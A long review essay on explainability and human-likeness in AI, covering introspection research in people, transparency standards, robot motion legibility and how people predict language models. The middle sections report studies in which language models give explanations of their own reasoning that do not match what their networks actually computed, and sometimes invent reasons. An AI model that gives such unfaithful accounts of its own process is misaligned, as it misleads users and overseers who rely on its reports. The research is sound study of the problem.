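Until someone runs a test like this, the sceptic has the stronger argument about the order of steps. But human-likeness can still help. Whether a rule seems simple depends partly on what the reader already knows. Doctors can also criticise a rule more easily if it is built from facts they already use, because they can compare it with their own reasons and notice, for example, that it ignores a patient's nitroglycerin. Designers can get these benefits by using people's concepts and knowledge, without copying every step of human thought.

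Copying human thought also has a drawback, because a machine that reasons differently may catch errors that people miss. Keswani and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also cite evidence that combining people with AI does not always improve results. A doctor may learn more from a second opinion that takes effort to understand than from one that repeats her own reasoning, as long as she can eventually understand it.

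Rudin's advice is hardest to follow for systems that hold conversations or interpret pictures, because nobody has a short rule to replace them. A reader may have to rely on whatever resemblance these systems have to people, which makes the idea that they should reason as we do more attractive. Premise 3 is also weakest for these systems, because people can't write down simple rules for how they themselves converse or interpret pictures.

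## The objection that people cannot explain their own judgements

People readily explain why they turned down a loan applicant or disliked a teacher, but psychologists have evidence that many of these explanations are wrong. This is a problem for the argument that machines should reason as people do. If a loan officer doesn't know what led her to refuse someone, a machine that faithfully copied her thinking would be subject to the same influences, and it is not obvious why people should understand them better in the machine.

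Designers could build a human-like machine from the reasons a person gives for her judgements. The machine would be readable, but if her reasons were wrong, it would copy her account of her thinking rather than the thinking itself. How serious this problem is depends on how often people are wrong about their own thinking, and on what they get wrong.

### Causes that people did not notice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) collects much of the evidence for this objection. In its best-known experiment, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when interviewers asked about it directly, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

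In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some of which were meant to prompt particular answers later. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the share of such answers from 10% to 20%. The students remembered nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason. Instead, they said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

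People also named causes that had made no difference. Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Students found the scene just as moving without this description, but 86% of those who had read it said it had added to the effect. Students who had not read it predicted that it would have added to the effect for them too.

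That last result suggests that people infer the causes of their reactions rather than observe them. If people observed their own minds, those who had read the description should have known something that the others could only guess. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people ask themselves whether something is the sort of thing that would cause such a reaction. On this theory, people are right about themselves only when the real cause is noticeable and plausible.

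Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged limits to their studies. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. A student who says her mother uses Tide may be partly right, since her mother's choice and the word pair may both have influenced her answer. The stocking experiment compares groups, so it can't show which of the people who took the right-hand pair would have taken it anyway.

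### Reasons for choices that people did not make

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving a false explanation. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

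People noticed 46 of the 354 swaps analysed (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% even counting those they reported in interviews afterwards. When they had unlimited time and the women in each pair looked quite different, they still noticed only 27% at the time. Johansson and colleagues called the effect choice blindness. Of the people who noticed none of the swaps, 84% said they would have noticed if someone had made such a swap.

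Independent raters then compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with those they gave after a swap, and found no difference in certainty, detail or emotion. After a swap, some people cited a feature that belonged only to the woman they had rejected. Others gave reasons that fitted only their original choice, such as her smile, when the woman in the photograph they were now holding looked solemn.

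*How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) presents this method as a continuation of Nisbett and Wilson's work. The 2005 paper raises a radical reading of the result, that people also make up the reasons for their real choices. The experiment doesn't establish this, because a true explanation and an invented one can be equally detailed and confident. People may also have few reasons to report when they choose between two strangers after a few seconds. The experiment does establish that a listener can't rely on confidence or detail to tell whether an explanation is true, and this applies to a machine's explanations too.

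### How far these results reach

The philosophical article *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics have misread the stocking experiment. It says they test whether people know what caused a mental process, when introspection should be about the process itself, and that they confuse introspection with reasoning about oneself or remembering. The distinction between a process and its causes is fair. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the stockings and that one pair felt smoother, without knowing that its position had influenced how it felt. But her report would still mislead anyone trying to predict what she would choose if the pairs changed places.

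The strongest evidence that people can explain their own judgements comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Their five studies had 1,144 participants in all. In the main studies, each person made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films to watch. Each option was described by nine features, which for homes included size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices and calculated how closely the reported weights correlated with them, with 1 being a perfect match.

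The average correlation was 0.80 in one study of homes and 0.86 in another, but only 0.57 for films. For comparison, *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, says that earlier research typically found correlations of 0.40 to 0.70 between weights measured in different ways. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report. With those people excluded, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. People knew less about how they had combined the features. Their reports of whether they had used particular shortcuts were better than chance but matched the estimates much less closely.

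Morris and colleagues also tested whether people were only inferring their method from their own behaviour. They showed other participants all the choices one person had made and paid them for describing that person's method accurately. These observers were less accurate than the people who had made the choices. This result is hard to explain if, as Nisbett and Wilson thought, people know how they choose only through general beliefs about what influences choices.

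The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of influence. Morris and colleagues asked about each feature that was supposed to matter. The shoppers were influenced by position, which none of them would have listed as such a feature. A loan officer may likewise know roughly how she weighed income against missed payments without knowing that an applicant's expensive suit made his income seem more secure.

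The objection to copying human thought is therefore weak for decisions that combine a few listed facts, which are also the decisions that short rules capture best. It is much stronger for impressions and snap judgements. Even then, an influence that people can't observe in themselves may be easy for others to describe. A machine that followed the simple rule "prefer the pair furthest to the right", for example, would be easy to understand once somebody had noticed the rule.

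### Are machines held to a stricter standard than people?

If people are often wrong about what moved them, it may seem unfair to demand more from machines. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that critics of opaque AI expect too much of it because they overestimate how transparent people are. Their argument seems to have four premises:

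1. People justify their decisions by giving reasons, not by describing the mental or neural process that produced them.
2. Such reasons are good enough for most practical purposes, including in court.
3. The transparency a decision requires depends on what is at stake, not on whether a person or a machine makes it.
4. Machines can provide explanations of the same sort.

If these claims are true, a rule that bans a machine until experts can inspect its inner workings requires something that no judge can supply, and it may exclude a system that makes better decisions. Zerilli and colleagues had in mind a proposal from a UK House of Lords committee, which said in 2018 that AI with a substantial effect on someone's life must be able to give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks.

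The argument draws on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means explaining and predicting behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires. For example, we can understand that Mary stayed at home because she is saving for a house, and knowing the state of her neurons would only make the explanation harder to follow. A comparable explanation of a machine's decision might be that a driver would have qualified for the cheapest insurance if no more than 10% of her driving had been at night.

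Premise 1 is correct, though the experiments with homes and films suggest that the reasons people give can reveal more about the process than Zerilli and colleagues allow. Premise 2 is less secure, because most people would also have accepted the reasons that Johansson's participants gave for choices they never made. Premise 4 holds for the insurance example, where the machine has an advantage over a human judge. The insurer can check the explanation by running the model again with less night driving, whereas nobody can make a judge decide the same case afresh with one fact changed. But the explanation is local, so it may not reveal faults that affect other drivers.

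The philosophers Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defend a stricter standard for machines. Like Zerilli and colleagues, they accept that decisions should be as transparent as is reasonably feasible. They argue that more transparency is feasible with machines, because engineers can inspect and change a program's design more easily than anyone can inspect or change a brain. People are also responsible for the machines they design in a way that they are not for each other's brains.

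One example is the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 189 people. A faulty sensor sent the stability system a false reading of the aircraft's angle, and the system pushed the nose down. In the language of beliefs and desires, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to lower it. This explanation is intelligible, but it leaves out that the design relied heavily on a single sensor, which is what investigators most needed to know.

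The example is convincing for systems that engineers design by hand, but less so for neural networks, because engineers can read all of a network's weights without knowing what procedure it has learned. They can still copy the network, run it on a million altered cases and switch off parts of it to see what changes. Loan officers can't be tested this thoroughly, because they would remember earlier applications and soon get tired. The principle of feasible transparency therefore supports demanding these tests of machines, even where it can't support demanding a full account of how they work.

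Günther and Kasirzadeh also deny premise 4 for some networks. Suppose a network decides whether a picture contains a dog, and the decisive factor is the colour value of one pixel raised to the seventh power, divided by the cube of another and multiplied by functions of two more. No belief a person could have corresponds to this quantity. An explanation in familiar terms would be an approximation, and nobody could check whether it was faithful to what the network computes. They conclude that such a network can be explained only in terms of its design.

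This argument seems to prove less than it is meant to. It gives a good reason to distrust the familiar explanation, but the formula about pixels won't help anyone understand the decision either. If neither kind of explanation works, the alternatives are to test the network's behaviour thoroughly or not to use it for that decision. *Accuracy is not all you need!* (2026) suggests a compromise: avoid AI that largely replaces human decision-making, but allow opaque systems to support people who can explain the decision themselves. That would give the person affected someone to question. However, a doctor swayed by a machine's recommendation might sincerely give reasons of her own that had little to do with her decision, as people did in the choice-blindness experiments.

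### What people can rely on besides explanations

The comparison between people and machines so far leaves out that people can often predict one another without an explanation, because they share bodies, upbringings and training. This makes human opacity much easier to tolerate. A nurse may know that a doctor will want another scan even if neither could say exactly what in the patient's appearance is worrying. Shared background can also mislead people, as when the students who had not read about the messy crib made the same mistake as those who had, because both groups had the same wrong idea of what makes a scene moving. But people don't share this background with a vision network, so they have little basis for predicting that it will treat a lizard as similar to a plant, and they need other evidence about how it will behave.

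People can also hold each other to the reasons they give. If a manager rejects a job applicant for lack of experience and then hires someone with even less, colleagues can accuse her of inconsistency. Some philosophers argue that giving a reason partly commits a person to acting on it, so even an explanation that was false at first can become a good guide to what the person will do.

Later choice-blindness experiments support this. When people chose again between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had been wrongly handed and had explained choosing. In another experiment, researchers falsely told people that they had expressed the opposite of their real view on a political question. Many accepted this and defended the new view. The change in their views was still present a week later, especially among those who had given reasons for the new view.

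When a separate program explains a neural network's decisions, its explanations don't change how the network makes later ones. If the program wrongly attributes a prediction of reoffending to a prisoner's age when the network used ethnicity, the network will go on using ethnicity. A language model is a less clear case, because its explanation becomes part of the text it continues and can affect later answers in the same conversation. But this gives no assurance about its answers to other people.

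The argument from commitment has limits. If a manager gives a false reason for rejecting an applicant and then follows it in later decisions, she becomes more predictable, but the rejected applicant still doesn't know why she was turned down. A machine's owner can also make the commitment that the machine can't. For example, if a lender tells an applicant that two more points would have changed the result, it could be obliged to approve her once she has them.

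It seems reasonable, then, to ask for the same level of assurance from people and machines, as Zerilli and colleagues propose, but to require different evidence. When a person gives a reason, her listeners share a background with her and can hold her to it. Neither is true of a machine, so its developers have to compensate, most obviously by testing it on many more cases than anyone would demand of a loan officer.

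### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Language models can also give explanations that don't match how they reached a judgement, and researchers can sometimes observe both the explanation and the process. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two-digit numbers. They approximated its network with a more readable one, whose units tend to respond to recognisable things, and traced which units contributed to the answer.

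To add 36 and 59, the network used two routes at the same time. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, and had in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The network then combined the two results to get the correct answer, 95, which is the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. The estimate can be quite rough, because any value between 90 and 100 leads to the same answer.

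When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. This method is correct, but the researchers found that the network had not used it. A user could not have discovered this from the answer, and might not have discovered it from a mistake either. The wrong answer 85, for example, could come from forgetting to carry the 1 or from combining a final 5 with an estimate that is too low, such as 88.

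The mismatch probably arises because the model learned the two skills separately. It learned to explain addition from text in which people explain it, and it learned to add because training adjusted its weights until its answers were right. Nothing in this process required the explanation to match the calculation. This resembles Nisbett and Wilson's theory that people explain themselves using general knowledge of what usually causes what. The model gave its explanation after its answer, so the example doesn't settle whether reasoning that a model writes before answering is more faithful.

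### Can a language model detect its own internal states?

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model's statements about itself can be more than imitation, which the addition example might seem to rule out. Lindsey, working at Anthropic, altered a model's internal state and asked whether the model could detect the change.

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Lindsey recorded the activations when the model was about to talk about a particular word, such as "bread", and subtracted the average for other words. He used the difference as the model's representation of bread. He then added it to the activations during an unrelated conversation, in which he told the model that researchers might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one. A trial counted as a success only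 if the model identified the word and reported an injected thought before mentioning it. If the model mentioned the word first, it could have worked out the answer by reading its own output.

Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two most successful models, gave these results:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Concept injected at the best layer and strength | Detected and identified in about 20% of trials |
| Nothing injected | No false reports in 100 trials |
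| Random numbers injected at a much higher strength | Injection noticed in 9 of 100 trials |
| Concept injected, but the model asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual | 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept |

The model made no false reports, so its successes are unlikely to be luck. Lindsey also checked that the injections did not simply make the model answer yes more often, by repeating them with unrelated questions to which the answer was no. But a detection rate of 20% under the best conditions is far too low to rely on. The model was also responding to an artificial disturbance, which is very different from explaining why it recommended refusing a loan.

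Another of Lindsey's experiments resembles choice blindness. He asked the model for the first word that came to mind after a sentence, but put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its answer. When asked whether it had meant to say this, the model usually said it was an accident. But if Lindsey had injected a representation of the word into the model's activations before that answer, the model more often accepted the word as its own and sometimes invented a reason for having thought of it.

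The model must therefore have used its earlier internal state to judge whether it had intended the word, which is more than imitation. But it also invented reasons, so one answer can mix a real report with a made-up one. The model rejected the planted word more reliably than people noticed the swapped photographs, but a random word is much easier to notice than a different face, so the comparison is weak evidence about which has better self-knowledge.

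Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the detection experiment with large open-source models. These models could also detect that something had happened, but they could not reliably identify what, and they often made up a concept. This makes the ability much less useful for explaining judgements. Someone who asks why a model refused a loan needs to know which facts counted, and she can't learn that from a report that something unusual was going on. Newer models have since surpassed those used in both studies and may well do better, since Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best. Among the other models he tested, however, capability did not predict success.

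### Telling a true self-report from a plausible one

Lindsey sets out four conditions for a true report of an internal state, and the addition example shows why they are needed.

- The report must be accurate. The explanation about carrying the 1 fails here.
- It must depend on the state it describes, so that a different state would have led to a different report. A model that calls itself a language model because developers trained it to say so is accurate but fails this condition.
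- The dependence must be internal. A model that reads its earlier answers and notices that they keep mentioning bread has learned something about itself, but anyone else could have learned it in the same way.
- The model must represent the fact that it is in the state. If an injection makes the word "love" more likely, a model may complete the sentence "I am thinking about love" without having registered anything about its own thinking.

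Lindsey has only indirect evidence that the models met the last condition. But the first two matter most to someone who wants to understand a judgement. An accurate explanation that changes when the real reasons change would be useful even if the model produced it by studying its own past answers.

Researchers can test these conditions without asking how convincing an explanation sounds. In an experiment Lindsey describes, Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o and a smaller model to make choices using randomly generated weights for different features. The models could then report the weights accurately without seeing any of their own choices, and further training improved the reports. Morris and colleagues ran a similar experiment with people, but they had to estimate the weights because they had not set them.

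The comparison with outside observers also applies to machines. If another model can describe the reasons for a decision equally well from the same information, the self-report provides no special insight. Lindsey cites work by Song and colleagues, who found that models predicted their own answers no better than would be expected given that similar models generally predict each other well.

A lender could apply the same approach to a language model that assesses loans. Its engineers could train one version to give missed payments a large weight and another to ignore them, confirm the difference on test cases, and ask both to explain the same refusal. If both cite missed payments, their explanations give a plausible reason for refusing a loan but do not reliably show how the model decided.

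## Human-like appearance and speech: do they help people predict a machine?

A borrower who chats with a lender's AI assistant can judge it only by its outward manner, such as its name, its friendly tone and its use of "I", whereas its engineers can run experiments on it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) reports that human-like traits can make people more likely to take part, follow instructions and feel supported, which gives designers good reasons to add them. But feeling supported by a machine doesn't mean that a person can predict what it will do next.

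### The intentional stance and its risks

The case for human-like machines starts from people's existing skill at working out what others want and believe. Dennett's intentional stance, which Zerilli and colleagues relied on to explain machines' decisions, uses the same skill to predict them. The observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it should believe in its position and want given its purpose, and predicts that it will do whatever best serves those wants. A chess player who cannot read a program's code can still predict that it will take an undefended queen, because she assumes it is trying to win. Dennett contrasted this with predicting a system from its design or physics, which usually takes far more knowledge and work.

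Taking the intentional stance requires little effort, but it depends on the machine pursuing its goals fairly well, so it works less well for a chess program that copies human mistakes. It doesn't require a human-like exterior, since people can take it towards a chess program on a plain screen. To improve prediction, a face or a voice would therefore have to add something, perhaps by prompting people to take the stance when they otherwise wouldn't, or by showing them more exactly what the machine is trying to do.

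The argument against human-like appearance and speech is that people use their knowledge of other people to guess at much more than a machine's goals. *Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) quotes the psychologist Nicholas Epley and his colleagues, who describe knowledge of humans as a "readily accessible base" for guessing about unknown agents. People may use this knowledge because it is at hand, whether or not it applies to the machine. They then assume the machine has the abilities and motives of a person who behaved the same way.

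In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025), participants watched an AI highlight people near railway tracks and rated its performance. Ratings fell by about 30 points when the AI missed someone who was barely visible, and by about 12 more when a human would easily have spotted the person. The participants seem to have expected the machine to find the same things easy as they did, although all it did was highlight people in pictures. The ratings suggest what people expected, but they do not test whether anyone could predict the AI's next miss.

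A human-like manner can also hide how a machine works. Mott and Williams point out that very different processes can produce the same social behaviour. One robot may select its greeting from a short list of actions, while a person in another room controls a second robot that gives the same greeting. A visitor can learn almost nothing from the greeting about what either robot will do in an emergency.

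### Predictable and legible motion

Robot arms allow a more precise test, because researchers can calculate what an observer should infer from a movement. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion from legible motion, which engineers had tended to treat as the same. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal expects. It is legible if an observer can quickly and confidently infer the goal from it.

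Suppose two cups stand 10 cm apart on a table, and a robot's hand starts 40 cm back, midway between them. The robot will pick up the cup on the right. Anyone who knows this will expect the hand to go straight to that cup, so a straight reach is predictable. But someone who doesn't know will be unsure for a while, because the hand sets off in nearly the same direction for either cup. If the hand first swings out to the right, that person can tell sooner which cup it will pick up, although someone who already knew would not have expected that path.

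Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, turned this into mathematics. They assume that the observer expects the robot to keep some cost low, such as the length of its path, and that a path becomes exponentially less likely as its cost rises. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal after part of the movement. If cost is simply length in centimetres, and both cups are equally likely at the start, the model reduces to roughly this:

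P(cup, given the movement so far) ∝ exp(−detour)

The detour is the extra distance the hand will have travelled if it now goes straight to that cup. On the straight reach, once the hand is 10 cm forward, the detour is zero for the right cup and 0.4 cm for the left, so the observer should be 60% sure that the hand is going to the right cup. If the hand has also swung 6 cm to the right by then, the detours are 1.4 cm and 3.3 cm, and she should be 87% sure. This whole reach is only 1.4 cm longer than the straight one, but under the model it is about a quarter as likely. To score a complete movement, *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025) averages the probability of the true goal over time, giving more weight to the early moments.

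Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea online with 432 people and three characters: a dot on a screen, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head was cropped out of the video. Some participants drew the path they expected and then rated how well a video matched it. Others stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. The legible movements scored 6.75 on a measure that combined speed and correctness, compared with 5.73 for the predictable ones and 2.5 for random guessing. The predictable movements scored 0.8 points higher than the legible ones for matching people's expectations, on a seven-point scale. Both differences were statistically significant, but the effects were small.

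The results for HERB are the most relevant to human-likeness. People expected the dot and the human to move in a straight line, but for HERB some drew straight lines and others drew curves. The researchers then asked five more people, who gave five different answers. One thought HERB's hand was so big that it would knock over the other object, one thought the robot would be more careful than a human, and one expected it to move one joint at a time. Having two arms did not lead people to expect HERB to reach like a human. People might have agreed more about a robot that looked more like a person, but it would then have had to move like a person too to meet those expectations.

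In a further experiment with the dot, people recognised the goal sooner as the curve became more exaggerated, but only up to a point. When the researchers asked 90 people to judge the first half of the movement, those who saw the widest curve were less confident than those who saw a moderate one, and more inclined to think that the dot was going to neither object. They had apparently stopped assuming that the dot was moving efficiently towards a goal, which is the assumption that makes a curve informative.

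These experiments measured only whether people could identify where the robot's hand was going, not whether they understood why it had chosen that object. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites other studies in which legible motion increased trust, comfort and perceived safety, but a person can feel safe beside a robot and still guess its goal wrongly. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) recommends that a robot yield or ask for clarification when its movements can't resolve an ambiguity.

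### A live display of a robot's priorities

Designers can show people what a robot is doing inside instead of making it more human-like. Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2017), in *Improving Robot Transparency*, tried this with R5, a small tracked vehicle that searches an area for people. R5 has six "drives", each with a priority and a condition that activates it. Roam, the lowest-priority drive, keeps the robot moving around. Detect Human takes over if R5 senses heat near an obstacle and has travelled far enough since it last found someone. The robot then moves about and flashes coloured lights to encourage the person to move, which helps its sensor confirm that somebody is there. If the motors begin to draw too much current, Protect Motors interrupts and R5 stops to signal for help.

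The display showed these drives as a diagram and highlighted the active parts as the robot ran. In one experiment 45 people watched a video of the robot, and in another 55 visitors to a science centre watched the robot itself. About half of each group also saw the display. Everyone then described in their own words what the robot was doing, why its lights flashed and so on. A researcher who didn't know who had seen the display marked the answers for accuracy.

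| | Robot only | Robot and display |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy out of 6, video | 1.86 | 3.39 |
| Accuracy out of 6, in person | 1.89 | 3.52 |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, video | 68% | 74% |
| Said they understood the robot's objective, in person | 50% | 89% |
| Thought the robot was thinking, video | 36% | 65% |
| Thought the robot was thinking, in person | 46% | 56% |

The display nearly doubled accuracy in both experiments, a result unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0065 and 0.0013). People's sense of their own understanding was again unreliable. Of those who saw only the video of the robot, 68% said they understood its objective, yet their average score was less than a third of the maximum.

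Participants readily took the intentional stance towards R5, a box on tracks, but they often attributed the wrong goals to it. Even some with degrees in science or engineering thought that it was making a three-dimensional map, looking for certain colours, or perhaps preparing to throw something into a bucket. These explanations were plausible given what was in the pen. R5 had no face to mislead participants, so designers can't prevent such errors just by making a robot look mechanical.

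Some of the improvement probably came from reading the labels, since a viewer who sees "Detect Human" light up already has much of the answer to a question about the robot's task. Labels are a good way to inform people, but the improvement doesn't show that viewers understood how the robot's priorities interact. They didn't have to predict, for example, whether R5 would keep looking for a person if its motors were straining. A test on new cases, like Muggleton and colleagues', would have been harder.

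More of the people who watched the video with the display said that the robot was thinking than of those who watched without it, though they didn't rate it as more intelligent. Wortham and colleagues had expected the display to make people describe the robot in less human terms. The difference between the video groups was only just significant, and the one found in person could easily be chance. Still, people can apparently learn more about how a machine works and continue to describe it as if it had a mind.

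### A talking robot and a robot dressed as a bee

In *The Muttering Robot*, Wortham and Rogers had a robot speak its decisions aloud as it made them, so that people who couldn't see a display could follow them. In their initial experiments, this improved understanding about as much as the visual display had. Speech is a human-like feature, but it probably helped here because it carried the same sort of information as the display. A control robot that talked about something unrelated to its decisions would have shown whether a voice helps by itself.

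In his 2018 doctoral thesis, *Using Other Minds*, Wortham suggests that talking robots may deceive us more easily than silent ones. People who watched a video of the talking robot became much more confident that they understood it. Their accuracy also improved, but average accuracy did not exceed 59% in any of the thesis's experiments, with or without speech.

In the thesis, Wortham also tested appearance by putting a simple bee-like cover on the robot. People rated the bee as more intelligent and more likeable than the bare machine, although the two behaved almost identically. These ratings don't measure understanding, but people also described the bee's behaviour more accurately, which is some evidence that a lifelike form can help, though this one wasn't human. However, the cover made the display less useful, apparently by drawing attention away from it. Wortham suggests that people looked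 at the bee more closely. This is a more plausible explanation than that they learned from comparing the robot with a bee, since its task was to search buildings for survivors, which bees don't do.

Wortham concludes that designers have a moral duty to reveal a robot's machine nature. Indurkhya, in *Is morality the last frontier for machines?*, argues instead that people will accept a machine's moral decisions only if it justifies them in psychologically compelling terms, even if it reached them by calculating probabilities. He also notes that engineers deliberately program robots to dance slightly out of time, because perfect timing looks mechanical. This may well make the robots more acceptable, but it gives the audience a false idea of how precisely the robots can move. A compelling justification could similarly mislead people about how a machine reached its decision, so Wortham has the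 better argument if the aim is to help people predict machines.

### Judging a language model by one answer

Most language models have no body, so people judge them by what they write. If a colleague answers a hard economics question correctly, it is reasonable to trust her with simple arithmetic. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied whether people reason similarly about language models, and whether the models meet the resulting expectations.

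Participants first estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements across 79 kinds of task, including law, mathematics and logic puzzles. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing the answer to one did not change anyone's estimate for the other, so the researchers concentrated on pairs where it was likely to.

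A small language model called BERT learned to predict when people would revise their estimates. Given one pair of questions that led people to revise and one that didn't, it would rank the two correctly 81% of the time. It predicted that people would revise more often after a wrong answer than after a right one. For example, a right answer to a basic question about colour should do little to raise people's expectations for a hard chemistry question, but a wrong answer should lower them.

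The machines did not follow the same pattern. Llama 2 70B calculated an economic quantity correctly but then got a sum wrong. It also kept track of players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed another that was almost identically worded. People who had seen the correct answer in each pair became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

Vafa and colleagues explain why this matters with two imaginary models. Both can do all arithmetic, and the second can also do multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. The second model is better because it can answer everything the first can, plus some calculus. But a user who sees it solve a hard problem may give it all her calculus problems. She may then get more wrong answers than she would from the weaker model, because she would trust that one only with arithmetic.

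To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them with the expectations BERT predicted people would have. When right and wrong answers counted equally, GPT-4 fitted expectations best, scoring 0.569 against 0.466 for the weakest model. When mistakes counted so heavily that a user should want to be 99% sure, GPT-4 came last with 0.379, and the weakest model came first with 0.392.

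The evidence for the reversal is weak. In the strictest setting, the score is close to the average doubt people would have had about questions the model got wrong. People would have given GPT-4 about a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it failed, and the weakest model about 61%. This one-point difference is too small to support much of a conclusion, given that it comes from 500 sampled pairs of questions and uses BERT in place of people. The more striking result is that people would have been far too optimistic about the questions each of the eight models failed. However, they couldn't adjust their expectations to a particular model, because the survey didn't name any. All eight models are also long out of date.

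These results concern understanding in the sense of knowing where a machine will succeed. They don't show that a conversational manner causes the errors, since the researchers did not vary it. Other work suggests that people predict a machine's abilities as if it were human. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes an experiment by Dreyfuss and Raux in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is hard for a language model. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't.

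### What a model's wording reveals about its confidence

People often hesitate or hedge when they are unsure of an answer, but a language model can sound equally fluent whether it is right or wrong, even when its internal calculations distinguish the two cases fairly well. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this information reaches the user.

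For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence as the probability it gave to its chosen answer. For short answers to trivia questions, they used the probability it gave to its answer being true. Participants saw only the question and an explanation that the model wrote after choosing its answer, and estimated the chance that the answer was correct. The researchers then calculated how often a randomly chosen right answer would receive more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect discrimination would give 1.

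| Model | The model's own confidence | People who read its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 |

People were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones, although the model had information that would have helped them. In further experiments, longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. Discrimination between right and wrong answers was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model gave only its answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure", a difference that could be due to chance.

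Those short phrases were more useful. People had less confidence in an answer when it was worded as unsure, and they could tell right answers from wrong ones better when the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers showed this improvement by selecting cases where the two happened to match, not by building a system that made them match. Participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't become more accurate, because they could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it.

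As with the muttering robot, human-like speech helped when the words depended on the machine's internal state. The experiment didn't compare "I am not sure" with a plain figure such as 46%, so it can't show whether the human phrasing mattered. Even honest wording can't give users more information than the model's own confidence does. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports discrimination, or how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, of 0.70 to 0.85 for realistic factual questions across a range of models and methods. In its example, a model that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold more than half of its correct answers to bring its errors down to 5%.

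### Advisers with names and faces

*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) tested human-like presentation more directly. Participants in an online experiment made 50 predictions about other people: whether someone earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. After a first guess, they received advice from three AI advisers and could change their answer. Each adviser was a decision tree that was right 70% of the time, and GPT-4o put the tree's main reasons into words. In the human-like version, the advisers also had names, photographs of faces and a conversational style.

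This made no significant difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on the advice. When participants disagreed with the majority of the advisers, they switched to the advisers' answer about equally often in both versions:

| Task | Plain advisers | Human-like advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 64% | 63% |
| Reoffending | 40% | 41% |
| Dating | 45% | 52% |

People's impressions changed a little more. In the dating task, they agreed more strongly that human-like advisers could save them effort (an average of 4.19 out of 6, compared with 3.30). In the income task, they felt more strongly that they had made the decision on their own initiative. One participant complained that an adviser called William was "a bit pushy".

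The experiment doesn't rule out a modest effect on behaviour. Each version of each task had only about 30 participants, and their rates of switching varied widely, so a true difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone unnoticed. Tsuchiya and Baba also separately recruited the people who saw the human-like advisers, and compared them with participants from an earlier part of the study.

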